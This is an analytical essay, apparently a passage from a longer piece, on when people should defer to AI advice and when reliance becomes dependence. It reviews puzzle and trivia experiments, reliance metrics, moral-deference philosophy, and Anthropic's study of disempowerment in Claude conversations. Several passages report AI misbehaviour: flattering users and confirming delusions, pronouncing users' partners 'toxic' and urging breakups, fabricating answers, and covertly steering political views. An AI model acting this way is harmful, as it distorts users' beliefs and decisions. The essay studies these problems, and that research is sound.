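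A user who can look up the answer, for example by comparing the AI's figure for a pension with the contract, will correct nearly all the AI's errors and rarely replace a right answer with a wrong one. The threshold matters when a user overrides an answer only because it looks wrong.

### Whether users can tell how reliable the AI is

The second premise requires the user to know that the AI is reliable on the relevant kind of question, but not to recognise which individual answers are wrong. A user who can't recognise wrong answers has more reason to follow an AI they know to be reliable, but also more to lose if they are mistaken about its reliability.

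People often learn from experience when to trust a machine. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end. If the prediction keeps being wrong, the owner soon stops believing it. An LLM's answer to a question about history or medication rarely gets such an obvious test, and few people seem to check it themselves. According to the paper, under 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click on a link to check the source.

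Users may rely instead on how the answer looks. Many LLMs display their "reasoning" step by step, but studies have found that these steps don't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Lack and colleagues argue that the display makes the AI look like a careful thinker and so worth deferring to. Their argument is conceptual, and they say that displayed reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference. But they cite research in which people trusted an AI more when it gave an explanation, even one with random content.

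#### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how people respond to an AI whose reliability they have not been told. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

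Participants with AI access had ChatGPT in a window next to the puzzles and could choose whether to use it. Instructions hidden from them made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short rationale.

In the first experiment, 121 people solved puzzles without AI and 238 had access to it. Those without it got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the AI was set to be correct, 25 points more than the group without it. When the AI was set to be wrong, they got 31.5% right, 14 points less than that group, though Shaw and Nave give the difference as 15 in their summary. People with access consulted the AI on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

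Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The 80% figure probably overstates how often the AI changed anyone's mind. People without AI got more than half of the answers wrong, and the faulty AI made the same mistake that people tend to make on these puzzles. Some of those who gave the AI's answer would have made that mistake alone, and others may have checked its reasoning and been fooled. The drop in accuracy is better evidence, because the group without AI shows how people would otherwise have answered.

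The results for confidence bear most directly on the second premise. People with AI access rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those without. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the AI gave more wrong answers, and they apparently did not notice that it was right no more than half the time.

They were still no worse off overall. An AI that is right half the time is slightly more reliable than people who are right 45.8% of the time, and average accuracy was a little higher with access to the AI in nearly every condition.

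| Condition | Correct without AI | Correct with an AI that was wrong about half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

These differences are small, and in the second and third experiments the figure without AI comes from a single puzzle per person. Still, people who deferred to this AI got about as many answers right as they would have alone and saved some effort, though they badly misjudged how much to trust those answers. The results therefore don't simply show that surrender damaged people's thinking.

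Time pressure made people less accurate with and without AI. Among those who used the AI at least twice, people with a 30-second limit answered correctly 71.3% of the time when the AI was right and only 12.1% of the time when it was wrong. People in a hurry were also no better at choosing which of the AI's answers to accept, following 67.4% of the right ones and 72.3% of the wrong ones.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, with entry into a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so people can become more selective without becoming more suspicious of every answer. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of money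 from that of feedback, and people who ask an AI everyday questions, such as how to deal with a landlord, usually get no such feedback.

Even this improvement would not have justified overriding a very good AI. The participants with rewards and feedback corrected 37.1% of the wrong answers they received and rejected 7.8% of the right ones, a ratio of about 4.8. If an AI is right 83% of the time, overriding it improves accuracy only when that ratio is above 4.9, so they would have done about as well by accepting everything. In the first experiment the ratio was at most 2.8, and overriding would have improved accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 73% of the time. People might well behave differently with a better AI, or on a subject they know. But these figures suggest that urging users to be more critical could easily make them less accurate, unless they also learn which answers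 to doubt.

#### Film details and "I don't know"

An answer from an AI can also affect whether people think they know enough to answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that hardly anyone writes about online so that the LLM, Step 3.5 Flash, would make something up, and its answers were almost always wrong.

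In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. The gap was larger, at 44% without AI and 3% with it. Whether people had asked for the advice made little difference. In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw no AI answer.

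Across the conditions in which nothing was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. Some people must therefore have given up a correct answer, or one they could have worked out, for a false one. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for saying "I don't know". They could therefore expect to make money by answering only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. The payments made people with and without AI a little more willing to say "I don't know", although Marcoccia and colleagues had expected less effect on people with AI. The payments also led people with AI to consult it less often and get more answers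 right.

The effect was far too small to protect them from losing money. In the experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question, people with AI declined to answer only 8% of the time and got 16% of the questions right. Based on the averages, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about three cents for someone without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the result can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. This doesn't quite follow, since the participants didn't know that the AI was unreliable. Someone who has found that LLMs usually get facts right has a decent reason to expect the right uniform colour, and no reason to say "I don't know" once they have an answer from a source they trust. Their mistake was to assume that LLMs' record on well-documented facts extends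 to the colour of a cartoon turtle. This is Lange's first condition, a question outside the domain in which the AI has proved reliable, and the participants had no easy way of knowing this.

#### How far the experiments apply to better AI

Both sets of experiments used an AI that was wrong far more often than current ones. Shaw and Nave instructed theirs to give wrong answers, and Marcoccia and colleagues searched for questions that theirs would fail. They also tried three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but often got the others right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually correct. If they do, that may not be bad, since people with a reliable source ought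 to say it less.

The experiments therefore cannot show how often following AI harms people in ordinary life, but they do show that people accept wrong answers almost as readily as right ones and that people's confidence is a poor guide to the AI's reliability. Better AI may not fix either problem. Research on older kinds of automation, which Marcoccia and colleagues cite, suggests that people check a system less as they come to trust it, so the remaining errors may be harder to catch.

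People who accept everything an excellent AI tells them can still end up with far fewer errors than people who carefully check a poor one. If an AI is wrong half the time and its users correct a fifth of its mistakes, 40 of every 100 answers end up wrong. If another AI is right 95% of the time and its users correct nothing, only five do.

Shaw and Nave accept much of this. They write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that the next question is when surrender is a good thing. They also call surrender an "uncritical abdication of reasoning", which is a little odd for something potentially optimal, but the two descriptions are compatible if one separates checking an answer from checking its source. A patient who spends a week finding a good surgeon and then accepts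 the surgeon's advice without argument was critical when choosing the surgeon. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes surrender as adopting an AI's decision without recognising that the AI has made it. By that description, someone who knowingly defers to a well-tested AI has not surrendered.

Neither set of experiments shows whether participants had decided in advance to trust ChatGPT or had stopped thinking. The researchers recorded answers, confidence and requests for advice, which would have been the same in either case.

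### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions want people to follow an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which they call "appropriate reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure this. It excludes studies that only ask people how much they trust an AI, because people may trust a system they seldom follow or follow one they distrust.

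Ten of the 22 experiments used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts accepting wrong advice as overreliance and rejecting right advice as underreliance. Its weakness is that it ignores what the person thought beforehand. If a person and the AI both correctly conclude that a mole is harmless, the traditional view counts this as appropriate reliance even if the person ignored the AI.

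Another ten used a method in which people answer first, then see the AI's advice and can revise their answer. The score includes only cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both.

| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Final answer | How the case counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
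| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect reliance on the AI |

This gives two scores. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always follows the AI gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

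The other two experiments tested whether AI's influence on people is beneficial or harmful. The terminology is not settled. When a person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, this is called "appropriate reliance" in the first approach, "correct AI reliance" in the second, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third.

The two-score method would improve on the puzzle experiments because it would show how many people gave up a right answer. But it requires everyone to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and people who ask an LLM at home often have not formed one. People may be much more willing to defend an answer they have just written down.

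High scores do not guarantee a better result than always following the AI, either. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 36% of the time, equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. The doctor scores highly, keeping 80% of their right answers when the AI is wrong and giving up 90% of their wrong answers when the AI is right. With an AI that is right 83% of the time, the doctor's final accuracy would be about 82.6%, slightly lower than if they had always followed it. They correct about 29% of the AI's errors and spoil only about 6% of its right answers, but the AI is right so much more often than it is wrong that the spoiled answers slightly outnumber the corrected ones.

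All these measures also depend on whether the AI's answer turned out to be right, which the user did not know when deciding whether to follow it. A person who follows an AI that has been right 99% of the time gets a lower score if this answer is wrong, even if they did all the checking that the stakes required. Someone who accepts a drug dose from an LLM without checking it gets a perfect score if the dose happens to be right.

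### Questions without a correct answer

Every row of the table above depends on knowing the right answer, and a question like "Should I take the job?" may not have one. Researchers can still measure how far a person moved towards the AI's suggestion, which is called weight of advice, but without a right answer they can't tell whether the person moved too far.

How a decision turns out only partly shows whether the advice was good. The person who takes the job learns what life is like in the new city, but never finds out what the next two years at home would have been. If they are happy, the advice may have been good, or they might have been happy either way. The washing machine's owner can compare its prediction with what happened a hundred times a year, while most people face a decision like this one only a few times in their lives, under different circumstances each time.

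The argument for deference has the same problem. Its first premise is that the AI is more reliable, which normally means that it gets a larger share of answers right. That premise has no clear meaning when no answer is right independently of what the person wants, and an 83% score on medical cases doesn't give it one. Levy discusses the philosopher Heather Battaly's related case of questions that nobody can currently answer reliably, such as whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. Taking a firm belief on such a question from somebody else is as much a mistake as forming one alone. Whether anyone should defer on moral questions is a separate dispute.

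Most personal decisions include some questions with right answers. The person with the job offer needs to know what the pension is worth, how long the train takes and what usually happens to patients with their father's illness. A good AI may be much more reliable than they are on the last question, and probably more reliable than anyone they could reach before the week is up. They can reasonably defer to it on that question after checking that it has the right diagnosis. Whether a weekly visit to their father is worth more than a higher salary is a different kind of question, and no test of an AI's accuracy has measured how well it answers that.

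## Whether the decision still expresses the user's own values

Someone who has lived with a partner for twelve years asks an LLM whether to leave. A very accurate model might forecast how often the couple would argue if they stayed together, or how long the person would be lonely if they left. But even with perfect forecasts, the person would have to decide how much a calm, rather dull home matters to them compared with the chance of something better, and whether a promise to stay still counts once they are unhappy. Two people with identical forecasts could reasonably make opposite choices. So an AI's advice can be factually correct and still wrong for this person, because it suits someone with other priorities.

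### Taking a verdict on trust

Philosophers were debating a similar problem before LLMs existed. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, is happy to depend on Google Maps to get around New York. He then imagines an app called Google Morals, which answers ethical questions just as readily. A user can't decide whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of an animal, so they type in the question and adopt the answer. Howell thinks something is wrong with this, even if moral questions have objective answers and some people know them.

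*Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* (2024) gives the usual labels for the two sides. Pessimists think that trusting someone's word on a moral question is importantly different from trusting it on other questions, and optimists deny this.

One explanation for the pessimists' unease is that reliable moral advisers are hard to identify, since checking their past verdicts requires already knowing the right answers. Howell doubts that this fully explains it. People can test an adviser on the questions they understand and then defer on others, and they trust scientists whose records they could never check. He also imagines someone with "moral amnesia", who has forgotten their values and discovers that they used to think abortion was wrong. Adopting the belief for that reason would be strange, even though they have no particular grounds to distrust their former self. By contrast,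 someone who had forgotten their wife's name should believe what they used to believe about it.

Another explanation is that the person who defers lacks understanding. Someone who leaves their partner because an LLM told them to may be unable to explain the decision to the partner, or to tell whether the reason for it still holds once the partner stops drinking. A third explanation is that the decision isn't really theirs. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* describes this as the idea that people shouldn't outsource certain beliefs at all. Mogensen (2015), in *Moral testimony pessimism and the uncertain value of authenticity*, links the unease to an ideal of authenticity but is unsure how much that ideal is worth.

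Reisner and Van Weelden (2015), in *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, argue that optimism is the more natural view, and that the supposed gap between moral and other beliefs is less intuitive than people assume. Even if everyone has equal access to moral truth, that doesn't help the pessimist. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* points out that everyone could in principle learn to repair cars, but most people haven't, so they are right to ask a mechanic.

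Howell accepts that deferring is often the best thing to do. Young children have to defer in order to become moral agents at all, and an adult who would otherwise do something wrong should usually take good advice. He thinks the fault lies in the person who needs to defer, or in what deferring does to them, rather than in the act. Pessimists also disagree about what the fault is. Fileva (2022) defends a moderate pessimism in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* but rejects its four main explanations, which appeal to understanding, feeling, virtue and autonomy.

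If an LLM's reasons persuade the person, they haven't deferred, and the objection about understanding doesn't apply. Howell distinguishes several kinds of true moral deference. The least troubling concerns only facts, as when someone asks what usually happens to children after a separation. In *derivative* deference, the adviser works from the asker's own values. Howell's example is someone who values both honesty and honouring their parents, and who asks a priest whether to lie when their parents ask if they were good parents. The priest weighs the two values for them. In *foundational* deference, which troubles Howell most, the asker takes on a value they didn't have before.

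An LLM can give derivative advice about whether to leave a partner if the person has explained what matters to them. If they type only "should I leave?", they may accept its verdict without noticing that they have also accepted the LLM's own ranking of loyalty, comfort and freedom. Howell thinks derivative deference is more troubling when people don't know which values the adviser used, and in this case they may not even know whether those values are their own.

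### Beliefs, values and actions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes almost the same distinction in its instructions for classifying conversations. If an assistant recommends a job because the user said they value stability, it is working from the user's values. If it recommends the job because the pay is better, it has assumed that money should come first, which the user may never have said. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and the conversations are with Claude.

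Their main concept is *situational disempowerment*. People are situationally disempowered to the extent that:

1. what they believe about the world is inaccurate;
2. their value judgements are not authentic, meaning true to their own values;
3. what they do, or what others do on their behalf, is out of line with those values.

An interaction with an AI is disempowering to the extent that it distorts the user's beliefs or value judgements, or leads them to act in ways that don't express their values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An AI might distort their beliefs by convincing them that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. If they know about the species, the AI might press them into putting economic need first, even though that isn't what they care about most. Or they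 might have the facts right and want to protect the forest, but be short of time and ask the AI to write their public comment. If the comment misstates their position, the action doesn't express their values, even though their beliefs and judgements are intact.

In the last case, the person can still write a comment of their own. The definition concerns what happens in a situation, not what people are capable of, so losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where they want to go. Losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on it.

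They treat deference the same way. Children defer to parents, and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority over them. They consider this disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that conflict with the person's values.

An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't condemn people for asking an AI for advice. If an LLM that knows someone's priorities well tells them to leave their partner, and those priorities support leaving, the person isn't disempowered, however little thinking they did. A pessimist about moral deference would object that the person may not understand the decision or feel that it is theirs. The definition also applies to people who have never used an AI. Someone who thinks alone for months and badly misjudges their partner is disempowered to some extent.

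### The Claude study

A transcript rarely shows a user's values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, the risk that a conversation will distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. They compare this to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about their own health, which creates potential for disempowerment. The patient is actually disempowered if the doctor fails to act in the patient's interests as the patient sees them.

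The researchers took a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each for the three kinds of disempowerment potential. It also rated four "amplifying factors", which might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowering in themselves: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, reliance on it, and the user's vulnerability. To protect privacy, software grouped similar conversations and wrote summaries of the groups for the researchers to read.

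Each rating was "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe". The table describes the upper three levels and gives the approximate rates that Anthropic published.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The AI flatters the user or lets a small error pass (1 in 60) | It supports doubtful beliefs or gives biased information (1 in 245) | It confirms delusions or makes things up (1 in 1,300) |
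| Value judgement distortion potential | The user sometimes asks for its opinion on values but keeps the final say (1 in 70) | The user regularly treats it as the judge of right and wrong (1 in 210) | The user systematically hands over moral judgement (1 in 2,100) |
| Action distortion potential | The user asks for direction on minor decisions (1 in 47) | The user regularly delegates significant decisions (1 in 113) | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life (1 in 6,000) |
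| Reliance and dependency | The user checks with the AI out of habit or is uneasy without it, but functions normally (1 in 150) | The user has difficulty functioning without it and is distressed when it is unavailable (1 in 450–500) | The user cannot function without it (1 in 2,500) |

Action distortion potential was the most common of the three kinds at the mild and moderate levels, but the least common at the severe level. This may be partly because the severe level is defined by decisions in several areas of someone's life, which a single conversation seldom covers.

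The reliance ratings have a similar difficulty, because the model had to infer from users' messages how they cope without the AI. Some evidence was clear, as in one group of severe cases where users asked for guidance before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. But someone who writes "I can't get through my day without you" may be exaggerating, and a user who really can't may never mention it. Disempowerment potential was more common when reliance or the other factors were more severe, though the study can't show what caused what.

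#### How far to trust the ratings

To test the classifier, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds because, on a four-level scale, a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

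Fifty conversations are also too few to confirm rates this low. A rate of 1 in 6,000 amounts to about 250 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the model wrongly rated as "severe" one in every 500 conversations that passed the first filter, that alone would produce about 220 cases. The rates could also be too low, because the filter removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential when the researchers tested it. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates. The figures do support the broader conclusion that severe cases are a very small share of conversations but could be numerous in total. At 100 million conversations a day, the researchers' rate for severe reality distortion potential would mean about 76,000 cases daily.

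#### Relationships

The rates varied greatly by subject. Sharma and colleagues report that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, although the chart on Anthropic's website shows a figure closer to 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, the most common subject.

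The 8% doesn't mean that Claude harmed one in twelve of these users. One of the researchers' examples of moderate potential is a twelve-message exchange in which someone asks questions that many people ask their friends: whether to text a person, what to say, whether the message was all right and how long to wait before replying.

In other conversations, users came much closer to handing over the decision about their partner. In one group with severe potential, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users they had to leave, though it had presumably heard only one side of each relationship. According to the summary, users made "relationship-ending decisions based directly on the AI's moral framings".

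Users rarely argued with such verdicts, and Anthropic stresses that they had usually asked for them. It describes people as voluntarily giving up their judgement and Claude as going along with this, rather than overriding them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes an experiment that may help explain why users argued so little. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an LLM that tried to change their minds. Some thought they were talking to a person, while others knew it was an AI. People argued less when they thought they were talking to an AI, because they saw little point in trying to persuade it, and were more persuaded as a result.

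### Regret and approval

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had been realised. They found apparent cases of distorted action in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, and of distorted belief in 0.048%, or about 720. In the cases of distorted action, users typically sent a partner, ex-partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

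The researchers think these rates are probably too low, since many people who regret a message don't go back and tell the AI. This is plausible, but it assumes that the detected cases are real, and regret is weak evidence of that. Someone may send a message that says exactly what they feel, get a cruel reply and wish they had kept quiet. Their regret shows that the message went badly, not that it misrepresented them. "It wasn't me" is better evidence, because it is about the message itself.

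A single transcript leaves out most of what one would need to know. It doesn't show whether the person in the twelve-year relationship had decided to leave before opening the app, whether they talked to their sister afterwards, or whether they left. It also doesn't show what they would have done without the AI, and even without AI, some people send their exes messages they later regret.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the problems that worried the researchers got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values. This is partly because the classifier used regret as a sign of such actions, and people seldom give a thumbs-up to something they regret. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still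 gave above-average ratings.

High approval doesn't show whether these conversations were good or bad for people. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it might reflect a lasting human wish to defer. The approval matters to developers because they often train assistants on human preferences, which could reward disempowering replies. The researchers tested this on 360 artificial prompts designed to draw such replies from Claude. When they used one of Anthropic's own preference models, which score how good a reply is, to select replies, disempowering ones became neither much more nor much less common.

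In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether Claude changed, people became more willing to confide in it, or different people started leaving ratings.

### Covert and open persuasion

The users in the Claude study mostly asked for guidance. An AI that steers people who haven't asked might be more worrying. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this kind of steering on 3,160 registered voters in three American states, using a chatbot built for the study. The participants first spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.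 The others had an ordinary version. At the end, some of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote by participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The margin of error for the 1-point shift includes zero, so covert argument may have had no effect.

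The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But this low exposure explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who encountered the argument was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were also shorter, at around 54 words per conversation compared with 212. Even so, people in this group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

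Asking an assistant "Should I leave my partner?" is more like the open conversation, since the user chooses the topic, stays on it and wants to hear a view. So for personal decisions, the experiment gives more reason to worry about conversations people start themselves than about hidden steering. It doesn't show that an ordinary assistant would change the person's mind nearly as much, because the open chatbot was told to persuade, the researchers chose a topic on which they expected opinions to be easy to move, and they measured the effect immediately afterwards. In the Claude study, the risk of false beliefs most often came from Claude agreeing with what users already thought.

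People can also change their minds without losing authenticity. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than world-championship debaters, apparently because it could supply more information more quickly. If the information is true and relevant, someone who changes their mind may understand the question better than before, and the new opinion is as much theirs as the old one. But Tomaino's result suggests that people inspect an AI's reasons less closely than a person's, so being free to reject them may not protect people much.

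### Values that form during the decision

Sharma and colleagues' definition assumes that users have values their judgements can be true to. By values, they mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations, rather than passing preferences, and they hold that people have to discover these for themselves. The definition fits someone who has always put honesty first and lets an LLM talk them into a lie. It fits less well when someone values both loyalty and independence and has never had to choose between them. They may rank the two only by making that choice. Until then, there may be no fact about which choice is authentic, and so no authentic judgement for an AI to distort.

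If the test were whether the decision matches the values the person held before the conversation, every change of mind would count as a distortion, even one that came from a friend's good advice. Howell's example of the moral amnesiac raises a further problem for this test, since adopting a value only because one used to hold it also looks like deference.

Comparing the decision with what the person thinks years later is no easier. They may come to value independence if they leave or loyalty if they stay, and be glad of their choice either way. Their later approval would then be partly a product of the decision being judged.

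It seems more promising to look at how the person reached the decision: whether they had the important facts, whether they could see which values the advice assumed, and whether they seriously considered rejecting it. These questions make sense even if the person had no settled ranking beforehand. They also address the understanding that pessimists about moral deference thought it lacked.

Undecided people are probably the most exposed. When participants in the persuasion experiment had no view on basic income, Velez and colleagues chose at random which side the chatbot would argue. The open conversation, if anything, had more effect on people near the middle of the scale, though this result depends on the method of analysis. An undecided person who came away in favour of basic income might therefore have come away against it if the chatbot had been assigned the other side. That makes it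 hard to say that the conversation merely uncovered what the person already valued, though a skilled human debater could have had the same effect.

*The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma in which people without AI help may become overwhelmed by complicated choices, while people whose choices AI constantly frames may end up living by priorities that aren't their own. Koralus proposes that AI ask open questions, as Socrates did, instead of steering people towards an answer. But questions can steer too, since "What do you owe him?" and "What would you do if you weren't afraid?" invite different answers. Koralus discusses a similar objection about how governments and employers present choices, and replies that many different wordings lead to roughly the same results. That may be less true for someone still working out what they care about.

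People can nevertheless recognise some decisions as not their own. Someone who can't rank loyalty and independence may still know that they would never break up with a person by text, or that their partner's salary is irrelevant to the decision. In 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found people who disowned a message, but no clear case of someone who recognised that their value judgements had been distorted. This may be because people can check a message against their values, but if the values themselves have shifted, they may have nothing left to compare them with.

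## What turns reliance into dependence

A decision can fit someone's values perfectly even if they could not have reached it without an AI. The test of whether they depend on the AI is what would happen if they had to manage without it. Heavy use alone doesn't prove dependence, as the estate agent's case showed.

Someone has become dependent on an LLM if they do worse without it than they did before they started using it. Merely doing worse when the LLM is gone doesn't show dependence, since losing any useful tool has that effect. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) notes that taking away an aid someone works closely with lowers their competence, just as removing part of their brain would. Suppose an LLM lets someone write in one hour a report that used to take four. If the report takes four hours again during an outage, they have only lost the time the LLM was saving them. They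 have become dependent if the report would now take seven hours or come out worse than it used to, or if they would no longer attempt it.

### Five separate problems

Suppose an LLM is unavailable for an evening. Five people who normally use it to write job applications each have a letter due the next morning.

- One has lost ability. She sets to work cheerfully, but the letter is worse than those she wrote five years ago.
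- One has lost the willingness to try. He could write as good a letter as ever, and knows it, but he leaves the page blank until the service comes back.
- One has lost trust in her own judgement. She writes an excellent letter and sends it convinced that it is poor.
- One is distressed. He writes a good letter and knows that it is good, but spends the rest of the evening anxiously reloading the app.
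- One can't cut down. She calmly writes a good letter, but she has been trying since the spring to stop using the LLM for letters, and tomorrow she will use it again.

Each of them has one problem without the other four. In real life the problems probably make each other worse, since people who doubt their judgement have a reason to stop trying, and people who stop trying get out of practice. Separating the problems is still useful because they need different remedies. Practice would help the woman whose letters have got worse, but the woman who underrates her letters may already get plenty of practice and needs someone to tell her how good they are.

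The earlier definition of dependence covers the first three problems, which are weakened ability, effort and self-trust. Distress alone doesn't meet it, since the anxious man managed without the LLM. Failure to cut down is harder to classify, because it shows only when the AI is available and the person wants to use it less, so an outage doesn't reveal it. Someone who has never wanted to use it less can't have failed to cut down, but that is little evidence of how they would cope without it.

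### Spectacles, satnavs, accountants and beginners

A very short-sighted driver who loses her spectacles can't drive home. Her eyesight has worsened over the years, so she fits the definition of dependence. Someone born equally short-sighted doesn't fit it, because nothing has weakened, but would be just as stuck. Losing the aid would therefore be equally bad whatever the history, but the history matters when judging what harm the aid has done. Spectacles didn't cause the driver's short sight, whereas an LLM might cause the weakness that it then makes up for.

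Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give calculators, satellite navigation and the internet as examples of aids that people welcome for saving effort but also suspect of damaging their minds. If two drivers' phones go flat in a strange town, one might buy a map, ask the way at a petrol station and arrive forty minutes late, while the other might cancel the visit and wait for a lift home. Both may have become worse at finding their way, but only the second can't readily do without the satnav. Someone who would navigate well again after a week of practice is also less dependent than someone who would need a year.

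Suppose a manager who once did her company's accounts now leaves them to an accountant and has forgotten how to do them. She depends on accountants in general but hardly at all on this one, because she could hire another if he resigned. She can't check most of his work herself, but auditors and the tax office check some of it. By contrast, few people have anyone check the advice an LLM gives them about their marriage.

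A junior programmer who has always worked with an LLM never learned to program without it, so he hasn't lost any ability and, by the definition, isn't dependent. But he would be more helpless in an outage than an experienced programmer who was out of practice. The important question in his case is whether he would have learned to program if he hadn't had the LLM. If so, using it may have kept him from learning a skill he hoped to build a career on. A florist who uses an LLM to build one website would probably never have studied programming anyway, so using it hasn't kept her from learning the skill.

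We can compare how people manage with the aid to how they would manage if it disappeared tomorrow. We can also compare how they would manage then to how they would have managed if they had never used it. The short-sighted driver does badly on the first comparison but has lost nothing by wearing spectacles, while the junior programmer may do badly on both.

### When dependence is harmless

Dependence is probably harmless if the aid is secure, the person doesn't need the missing skill to check it, and they would endorse relying on it after thinking it over. Spectacles easily meet all three conditions. The manager's reliance on an accountant meets them fairly well, because accountants can be replaced and other people do some of the checking.

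Access to LLMs is fairly secure for many purposes because several companies offer similar assistants. Someone who uses one to plan meals could switch to another within minutes, but switching would be harder for someone whose assistant holds two years of conversations about their marriage.

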